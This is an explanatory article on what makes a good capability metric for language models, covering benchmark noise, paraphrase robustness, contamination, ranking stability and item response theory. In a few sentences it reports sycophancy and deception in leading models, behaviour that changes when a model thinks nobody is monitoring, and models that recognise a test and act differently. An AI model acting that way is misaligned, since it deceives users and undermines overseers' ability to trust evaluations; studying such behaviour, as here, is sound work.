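# What Makes a Good Capability Metric for Language Models: Robustness, Interpretability and Operational Meaning

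## What is a capability metric, and what are the three properties asked of it?

A capability metric is a rule that turns a language model's recorded behaviour on tasks into a number, which people use as a measure of what the model can do. The most familiar is the percentage of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are a rating fitted to wins and losses, the length of job a model can finish, or the money it makes in a simulated business. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and regulators increasingly ask for them, but shared standards for producing them are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

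People who rely on a capability metric want it to stay stable when irrelevant details of the test change (robustness), to have a meaning they can state correctly (interpretability), and to correspond to something they can observe or act on (operational meaning). Following one number from start to finish helps show why a metric might lack any of these properties.

### From tasks to a claim

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. Suppose a developer announces that a model scores 77% on it. To produce that score, someone first had to choose the tasks, in this case questions with known answers on which blind guessing would score 25% on average.

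An evaluator then wraps each question in a prompt and sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares four widely used software packages for this step, and no two present the question the same way. One prompts the model to think step by step at temperature 0, another does so at 0.5, and a third prompts it for only the answer letter at temperature 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is within the noise, since the standard error for a model that gets 77% of 198 questions right is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points.

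The company hosting the model can also affect its score, and for open models this turned out to matter more. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. Epoch counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, so score differences partly reflected the hosts' reliability.

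Next, a program searches the reply for the chosen letter and compares it with the answer key. This parsing step can affect the score. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at coding between updates because it had begun formatting its code in a way the scoring rule could not handle. For open-ended answers, a second language model often does the grading, and the choice of grader can also shift the score.

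Agents are models that act over many steps with tools. Testing them also involves a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The evaluator then combines the results, choosing whether to count one attempt per question, the mean of several, or the best. A plain average gives every question equal weight. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, treats an agent's score as a function s(x) of the money, time or tokens x spent on the task. A single reported score is one point on that curve, so it depends on the evaluator's choice of x unless the curve is nearly flat.

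The last step is to make a claim from the score. "77% of these 198 questions" becomes "77% on questions like these", which is then easily stretched to "expert-level science". NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of the fixed questions answered correctly, from generalized accuracy, the expected share answered correctly across the wider population of similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, NIST warns that the two may differ and need different calculations.

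Together, these choices can change a score considerably. In October 2024, the announced GPQA-Diamond score for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because evaluators often don't report their prompts and temperatures. Developers' scores on this benchmark have since come to match independent runs, but they still depend on the same choices.

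### What the score is evidence for

Even a perfectly executed chain produces only a record of behaviour. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who infers ability from that record already holds a theory of what being capable means, usually without stating it.

The unstated theory behind most benchmark averages is classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

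φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. This assumption is tolerable for people, since a tired candidate misreads an occasional question. Language models make more systematic errors, and their performance changes with phrasing, sampling settings and earlier conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each of these influences. Adding questions does not average out the phrasing term if one team wrote them all in the same style.

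One experiment tested how much the choice of theory matters by running seven open models on eight tasks and analysing the answers in four ways. One model from the Qwen family had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task. Item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder. Two other analyses broke performance into skills. The one that included a separate skill for world knowledge gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning on the same answers, since it could attribute some failures to missing knowledge. The ranking of models was mostly the same under accuracy and item response theory, so in this experiment the choice of theory affected what the scores meant more than how the models ranked.

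One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, which need only be quick and standard enough for developers to see whether a change helped. Jo and Wilson reply that even this use commits the developer to a view of which variation is noise. The objection seems fair inside a laboratory, but it is weak when the score is used outside the laboratory to claim what a model can do.

What kind of thing, then, is an ability? Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, answer that it is a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass sitting on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure that, an engineer keeps the glass the same, varies the force, and records how often such glasses break. For a language model the corresponding quantity is

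p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest (say, a correct answer), π stands for the features of the situation that should matter, and θ for the properties of the system. In arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The measurement is the whole curve, or something read off it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

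A benchmark average lacks this structure. Voudouris and colleagues compare using one to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat, using eight improvised indicators (tubes of unknown liquid with a mark on each, a piece of chocolate, two people's hands). If five respond, the tea is given a temperature of 62.5%. This figure rises with the real temperature, but it also depends on which indicators are used.

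This standard is demanding, and its proponents admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model. Their arithmetic example is a sketch without data. The account works better as a description of what a score leaves out than as a test that current metrics could pass.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, whereas a propensity is what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues say the difference lies in π. Capabilities show in how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, such as longer numbers to add, while propensities show in how it varies with incentives, such as a hint that nobody is monitoring.

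A raw score mixes a model's capability with its willingness to answer. For example, a model that refuses 90 of 100 chemistry questions and answers the other ten correctly scores 10%, which reflects its willingness to answer far more than its knowledge of chemistry.

Harding and Sharadin build the distinction into their definition. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and it counts as trying when being directed at the task is the best explanation of its output. They propose a behavioural test for trying, in which the output should change when the relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant part does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would still output 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so it was not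 adding. The same test can detect a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input is relevant, and a model that tries on only a few questions provides little evidence about the rest.

Researchers also disagree about which system a capability belongs to. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its trained network and count prompts, scaffolds and filters as background conditions. Voudouris and colleagues think no single boundary is right for every purpose, and ask only that evaluators state which system they measured. The choice matters because a content filter can stop a product from giving dangerous instructions even though the underlying model can still write them.

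### The three properties

**Robustness** means that the score and the ranking of models change little when someone alters features of the test that should not matter, but still respond to real differences in ability. Without robustness, a good score may not reflect ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's, so the tutor starts looking for another explanation of the good marks. The metric must also respond to real differences because a rule that gives every model 50 points is stable but useless.

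**Interpretability** means that a reader can correctly say what a value means and what a difference between two values means. (The term also refers to the separate study of models' internal workings.) A stable index can still lack this property. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, but acknowledges that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. Differences between percentages can also be hard to interpret. If one developer's models improve from 90% to 99% while a rival's improve from 80% to 95%, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. But on a base-10 logarithmic scale of error rates, which an engineer who cares about reliability might use, the gap more than doubles, from 0.3 to 0.7. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the distance between the US and China can grow on one metric and shrink on a closely related one, and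 that the right choice depends on how usefulness changes with the measured score.

A metric has **operational meaning** if its value equals, bounds or predicts a quantity someone can observe or act on, such as a probability of winning, hours of work or money lost. One metric that METR reviews divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 50 cents and has a 25% chance of success, a correct answer costs $2 on average, which a buyer can compare with a human's fee. This assumes that retries are independent and that the user can recognise a correct answer.

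A metric can also be easy to understand but lack one of the other properties. The profit an agent makes from a month of simulated trading is measured in dollars, which mean something to anyone, but it may vary widely from one run to the next. The share of 198 fixed puzzles that a model solves is easy to explain, but it may not predict how the model does on any other task.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026), which measures how models perform as the load of instructions grows, similarly requires comparability, interpretability and applicability beyond the instrument. Psychological testing has an older pair of terms, reliability and validity. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between test-takers, Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(ε)). The rule that gives everyone 50 points produces no variation, so its constant scores don't count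 as reliable. Robustness is a stricter requirement than reliability because it also covers the systematic shifts that the classical model leaves out.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Robustness helps but is not enough, since a vocabulary test can give very steady scores and still be a poor test of arithmetic. Operational meaning is closest to what Harding and Sharadin call ecological validity, the resemblance between the test and the setting where the model will be used. Interpretability does not correspond exactly to any kind of validity, since a valid test can report its results on an arbitrary scale. Validity is often the weak point in practice. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, cited by Voudouris and colleagues, found that nearly half aim to measure something whose definition is contested or missing.

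### Strategic behaviour and a small game

All of this is harder when the task involves other agents. Strategic behaviour is choice where the result depends on what other agents choose, as in bidding, bargaining or poker. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the sycophancy and deception already seen in leading models are arguably evidence of strategic behaviour, and calls for better predictions of how more capable systems will act. A metric for such behaviour requires choosing an opponent, which adds to the choices that separate the task from the claim. The choice of game matters too. *GENSTRAT*, a benchmark that generates new two-player card games, argues that results on a few fixed, well-known games are a poor guide to the varied situations models meet in use.

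We can define the terms using a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players, Row and Column, simultaneously choose A or B. The table gives Row's payoff, the amount Row receives. The game is zero-sum, so Column loses whatever Row gains.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row plays B** | −1 | 1 |

A best reply is a choice that earns a player the most against a given opponent's strategy. If Row always plays A, Column's best reply is B. Row would then switch to B, Column would switch to A, and Row would go back to A, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The players can reach a stable pair by using mixed strategies, which pick each option with a set probability.

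Let Row play A with probability p. Row's average payoff is then

- 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if Column plays A,
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if Column plays B.

A Column player who knows p will pick whichever option gives Row the lower payoff. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so Row's guaranteed payoff is highest where they are equal. Setting 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 0.4 and a payoff of 0.2. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation has Column play A with probability 0.4, which limits Row to an average of 0.2 whatever Row does. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The value of the game is 0.2, the average payoff that Row can guarantee and that Column can stop Row from exceeding.

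Two Row players, Steady and Leaning, use different strategies. Steady plays A with probability 0.4, the equilibrium mixture, and Leaning plays A with probability 0.6. Steady averages 0.2 a round against every opponent. Leaning averages 0.8 against a Column player who always chooses A but loses 0.2 a round to one who always chooses B, a weakness that game theorists measure as exploitability. Against a Column player at equilibrium, Leaning averages 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, the same as Steady, so their average winnings won't distinguish them however many rounds they play.

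## When is a metric robust, and how can this be tested?

Average winnings against an equilibrium opponent are stable over a long match, but they don't distinguish Steady from Leaning. A robust metric must be both stable and sensitive to real differences, so average winnings meet only half of the definition.

Evaluators can easily forget about sensitivity, a metric's ability to tell models apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four similar questions that are easy for people, running each question six times. One of its measures is the chance that a model gets at least one right answer in 16 attempts at a family. This measure is very stable but nearly useless for telling models apart, since it lies between 98.5% and 100% for every model. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its accuracy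 on a single try fell from 95.6% to 90.9%, but the 16-attempt measure stayed at 100%.

A sensible check is to include a model that everyone agrees is weaker, or the same model with less time to reason, and see whether the score drops. Consistency measures need this check too, because a model that fails nearly everything has few right answers to lose. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. On the benchmark's finance questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% for accuracy and had the highest robustness score of the 14 models listed.

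### Robust metrics and robust models

An unstable score can come from a weakness in the model or a defect in the test. Suppose a model answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase. If the paraphrase means the same thing, the model has a real weakness and the drop is worth reporting. If the paraphrase leaves out a condition, the test is defective. The scores are identical in the two cases, so someone has to read the questions to tell which one it is.

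Test defects can change scores substantially. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed models' answers on six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong involved a grading error, an incorrect reference solution or an unclear question. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The model was the same, but the two scores come from slightly different tests because the physicists removed some flawed questions and repaired others.

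A robust metric can also show that a model is not robust. Average accuracy over twenty wordings of each question may be very steady even when the model's individual answers change from one wording to the next.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test is to vary one factor, hold the rest fixed, and compare the resulting shift with the gap between models.

| Factor | What to change | What to hold fixed |
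|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase each question several ways, with people checking that the meaning survives | Questions, answer format, settings, grading |
| Answer format | Reorder the options, or request the full answer instead of a letter | Content of the questions, settings |
| Parser | Run a second extraction program and read the replies on which the two differ | The saved replies |
| Sampling run | Repeat the same prompts at the same temperature | Everything else |
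| Choice of items | Score random halves of the test, or a new set written to the same specification | Prompts, settings, grading |
| Judge | Have another model and some people grade the same replies | The saved replies and reference answers |

The parser and judge tests are easy to run because they need no new answers from the model, but they require the original parsing and judging rules, which some testers publish. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has sections on the pattern the firm uses to extract multiple-choice answers and the model it uses to check whether two answers are equal. Parser errors are especially harmful in games, where a misread reply can be recorded as a move.

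Each test should include at least two models. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 65%, and a new wording lowers both scores by 3 points. The comparison is robust to the new wording even though the scores are not. If A instead loses 6 points while B gains 1, the order reverses. Statisticians call a shift that affects all models equally a main effect, which cannot change a ranking, and one that differs between models an interaction, which can.

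Kelly and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their own grading. They had a second model review the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. This check could not catch wrong answers that the judge had accepted. They also recalculated the scores with refusals, cut-off answers and software errors counted as correct. That raised one model's score by 5 points but swapped only three neighbouring pairs in the ranking of 18 models.

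Changing one factor at a time can miss problems that appear only in certain combinations, such as a parser that fails only with one answer format. Evaluators should therefore test the factors in combination when practical, trying every format with every wording.

### How much of a difference is noise?

The standard error in the GPQA-Diamond example came from a general formula for a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right:

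√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about ±6 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions, and a margin of ±2 points would require about 2,000.

Comparing two models on different questions is noisier still. If a second model scores 76% on another 200 questions, its 6-point lead has a margin of about ±9 points. But evaluators usually give both models the same questions, so they can compare the models using only the questions that one solves and the other doesn't. If the second model alone solves 20 questions and the first alone solves 8, the standard error of the difference is √(20 + 8 − 12²/200) / 200, or 2.6 points. The margin is then ±5 points, which makes the same 6-point lead just distinguishable from zero.

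These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which fails when several share a passage, a template or an author. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ measures how similar a model's results are within a group, from 0 (no more than by chance) to 1 (identical). For the top 12 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.20, so its 544 questions carry about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. If the 200 questions in the example came in groups of four with ρ = 0.2, the margin would grow from ±6 to ±8 points.

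Repeated runs reduce only some of the noise. Suppose the model with 70% always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. The total variance of a single answer, 0.21, then splits into 0.16 from differences between questions and 0.05 from chance within a question. With k runs per question, the standard error is

√((0.16 + 0.05/k) / n)

Going from one run to ten on 200 questions shrinks the margin only from ±6.4 to ±5.6 points, because more runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Someone who cares only about these 200 questions can ignore the variance between questions (0.16), and for them ten runs cut the margin from ±3.1 to ±1.0 points. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy (on these questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions) matters because the same data give very different margins for the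 two.

Analysis of variance extends this split to more factors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used it on nine open models and six datasets, and found that no single factor they varied, such as the prompt or the temperature, explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores. They call this a minor effect, but even a small share can matter, because most of the variance in right-or-wrong answers comes from some questions being harder than others. On the dataset with the largest effect, where models averaged 73%, a share of 0.5% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between prompt versions, which is about as large as the widest gap between models ranked next to each other. Because this is a main effect, meaning an average shift across models, it would change the models' scores more than their order.

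Evaluators often use a bootstrap for more complicated metrics that have no simple formula for an interval. To get an interval for *Humanity's First Exam*, an evaluator draws 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing whole families keeps related questions together. The method fails when a model passes every family, because every draw then gives 100% and the interval has no width. Kelly and colleagues used the Wilson interval for that case, which gives 97.3% to 100% for 136 successes out of 136.

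All of these margins describe what would happen with more questions or runs of the kind already in the test. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats whether results generalise to differently worded items and other formats as a separate question that comes before the statistics.

### Measuring whether a ranking is stable

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models. It counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and without ties is

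τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With five models, swapping two neighbours reverses one of the ten pairs, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau counts a swap at the bottom of the table the same as one at the top, so it helps to report separately how often the top-ranked model changes.

Another test is the leave-one-out refit, in which an evaluator removes one question, task or model, recalculates everything, and checks whether the order holds. Removing one model can change the order of the others. For example, suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. A beats B on the first two and loses on the third, so A averages (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and B averages 1.67. Two weaker models then join, losing to both A and B on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third, where A drops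 to fourth. A now averages 2.0 while B stays at 1.67, so B leads even though neither model has changed an answer. Removing either newcomer ties A with B, which would warn an evaluator that the lead depends on which other models are included. Duplicated opponents and prompts can distort ratings in a similar way.

### What rewording and repetition reveal

Prompt format was once a very large problem. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that trivial formatting changes that preserved meaning could move accuracy by up to 76 points, though this was the extreme case and the models they tested are now old. Epoch AI found a 6-point spread for gpt-oss, which was within the noise, and this is a better guide to recent models.

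A small change in the average can hide larger changes in individual results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. A language model paraphrased each question, and the researchers removed paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or that failed either of two automatic checks for preserved meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks 92% to 98% of the time on a sample of about 1,250 pairs. The tested models ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs could not explain any differences.

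Average accuracy on the paraphrases was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both on the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, but only because gains and losses cancelled out over the 23% of questions where the two results differed.

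These maximums need careful interpretation, because on the factual benchmarks "conflicting" includes cases where a model answers one wording of a question and declines another. The same Qwen model had conflicting results on 47% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, but got only about 1% of them right, so most of the conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

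Faulty paraphrases also account for some of the measured instability. When the researchers required a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini but stayed at 18% to 19% for the smallest Qwen model. Faulty paraphrases therefore caused perhaps half of the stronger model's mismatches, while nearly all of the weaker model's seem to reflect real instability.

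Faghih and colleagues also report how many questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and how many it answers correctly in every wording. In some cases the first figure was 30 points above ordinary accuracy, which they interpret as the model failing to retrieve knowledge it has. Adding wordings can only raise the first figure and lower the second, so the gap between them can be compared only across tests with the same number of wordings.

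*Humanity's First Exam* combines variation with repetition. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, clause order or visual details. The task stays the same but the answer may change. If a model gets c of its six runs right on a question, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. Six correct runs give 1, but five give only 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for a family's four questions gives its score, which estimates the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

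Much of that fall is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 1% chance of failing each attempt would succeed on all 16 only 85% of the time. The stricter score mostly reflects the same failures, counted for a user who needs every answer to be right. It does separate models somewhat better, because the gaps between them grow faster than the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family measure, a more than fourfold increase, while the margin of error on the gap grows about threefold.

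The pattern of failures is more informative than the drop. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question would never have revealed the first kind of inconsistency, because the model always failed that variant while solving others in the same family. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Reviewers had approved that family, so the variant may just be harder, though a flaw they missed would produce the same pattern.

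The 86% comes only from questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so it doesn't estimate everyday reliability. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so the results don't show that people would do better by the same standard.

### Does robustness come with competence?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness appears once a model has mastered a task and is not a separate trait. They ran nine models on 100 examples from each dataset under 24 combinations of wording, number of worked examples, added noise and temperature, and counted an example as robust if all 24 outputs agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On a film review task where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of examples. The researchers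 conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less effort, since robustness will improve as models do.

Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model that gets everything right must also be consistent. The researchers try to account for this with a baseline that assumes each of the 24 attempts succeeds independently at the model's average rate. On the film reviews, this baseline predicts consistency of only 33% to 54%. But it treats every example as equally hard, so beating it shows little more than that some questions are easier than others. The model in the earlier example, which always solves 60% of its questions and has an accuracy of 70%, would be consistent on at least 60% of them, while the baseline would predict 0.7²⁴, or practically zero.

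One of their comparisons is also evidence against this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.

The results of *Humanity's First Exam* fit the competence reading better than the paper's emphasis suggests. Single-try accuracy and the 16-out-of-16 measure rank only 2 of the 153 pairs among the 18 models differently. Still, even the best models, at 98% accuracy, were not fully consistent.

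An experiment could distinguish the two readings by giving models several paraphrases of each question in a task they have nearly mastered, and running each paraphrase several times. If instability is only unfinished learning, a model's answers to two paraphrases should differ about as often as its answers in two runs of one paraphrase. If sensitivity to wording is a separate weakness, answers should differ more often across paraphrases than across runs, and the size of that gap should vary among models with the same accuracy. The existing data don't settle this because Faghih and colleagues took one answer per wording, and Kelly and colleagues' variants changed more than the wording.

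The dispute matters to evaluators mainly on easy tasks. Both readings predict instability on tasks that models have not mastered. New benchmarks usually contain such tasks, so perturbation tests are still worth running there.

### Contamination

Contamination means a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. It is a robustness failure because a score should not depend on whether a question was already on the internet. The direct test is to write new questions to the same specification and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions.

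The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so this test needs a control. Suppose a recent model scores 10 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones. If a model trained before the old questions came out also drops by 10 points, difficulty explains the fall. If the older model drops by only 2 points, the other 8 may be due to the recent model having seen the old questions in training.

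Evaluators can also keep questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. The public questions rank models almost exactly as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If future models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely explanation. Private questions can still leak, because testing a closed model means sending them to the company that runs it.

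Rewording old questions is an easier test to run, but its results are harder to interpret. Rewording can change a model's results for reasons other than memorisation. Faghih and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed the original question and then solved a paraphrase, which memorisation cannot explain. A fall in accuracy after rewording is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless it is clearly larger than the fall for models that could not have seen the test.

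Fresh questions do not solve a related problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish leaked test data from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of task in the evaluation when training a model. They do not consider this cheating, but it still distorts comparisons. A model that has practised thousands of similar multiple-choice questions will do well on new ones too, and may beat a better model that has not. (Models that recognise a test and behave differently are another matter again.)

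### Are rankings steadier than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of that paper, has studied why benchmarks worked despite problems like these. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers reused public test sets for years against statisticians' advice and still made progress.

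Hardt explains this by arguing that rankings transfer from one dataset to another even when scores do not. The best example involves ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark that dominated the 2010s. Researchers deliberately built a dataset, ImageNot, that matched ImageNet only in size, and trained the main models of that period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In terms of the earlier distinction, changing the dataset had a large main effect and little interaction.

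Hardt does not think this carries over to language models. ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, whereas language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed data, which leaves some better prepared than others for a given test. Language-model leaderboards also combine many tasks, and Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter ranking the models. More varied tasks make the combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the top models, as in the example with A and B.

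The evidence suggests that language model rankings are more robust to rewording a benchmark than to switching to another one. Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording benchmark questions lowered scores but largely preserved the order of the models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between benchmarks, which means that two benchmarks agree on the order of about 76% of model pairs on average. Agreement was hardly better among benchmarks of the same skill, such as the two mathematics tests, at 0.55.

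Zhang and colleagues then trained every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it, so that all the models had the same preparation. Average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ordered 88% of model pairs the same way on average, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This is good evidence that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. However, the new ranking measures how well a model could perform after adaptation, rather than how it performs as released. That may suit a company choosing a model to customise, but not someone using a chatbot as it comes. The method also works only for models that the evaluator can train, and the experiment covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

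## When is a score interpretable, and how can this be tested?

A stable ranking shows only that one model did better than another, and readers usually want to know more. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). To interpret this, a reader needs to know what ability the index measures, what one point means, and whether five points is a large difference.

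The first of these is often unclear even for a single benchmark. In the review mentioned earlier, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half of the benchmarks target something with a contested or missing definition. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Tasks can also be narrower than their labels suggest. For example, a competition that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score on its questions is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

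### Three kinds of scale

The meaning of a difference between scores depends on the kind of scale. Scales are usually classified by how much someone could relabel the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What can change freely | What a reader may conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Everything except the order | A is better than B | Places in a race |
| Interval | The zero and the unit | The gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D | Degrees Celsius |
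| Ratio | Only the unit | A is twice B | Kilograms |

For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

The same number can be on a ratio scale for one purpose and an ordinal scale for another. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has twice as many right answers as a model that answers 30, but this doesn't make it twice as able. If the test's author adds 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 80% and 65%, and the first is only 1.23 times the second, although neither model has changed. As a measure of ability, the percentage can therefore do little more than rank the models.

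### Item response theory

Item response theory tries to separate a model's ability from the mix of questions it happened to get. Its standard formula for the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1.5, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the same model would have a 62% chance.

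A program estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded right and wrong answers. The models don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as they have enough questions in common.

The data cannot determine a zero for θ. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so all the predictions stay the same. The data can't determine a unit either, since doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the predictions the same.

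Even the spacing depends on a convention. Let T = e^θ and B = e^b. The formula then becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (B/T)^a)

which gives exactly the same predictions. Three models with θ = 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, but their values of T are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is now almost three times the first. No set of answers could show which version has the "true" spacing.

θ still has a useful interpretation in terms of odds. The odds of a right answer are P / (1 − P), and a one-point rise in θ multiplies them by e^a, where a is the question's discrimination. A point therefore has a fixed meaning in terms of odds if all the questions have the same discrimination, but otherwise the factor varies from question to question.

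### What five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index mean

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which plays the role of discrimination. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index stitches 41 benchmarks together through the models that took more than one of them. If many models took both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two tests are, and this makes it possible to compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

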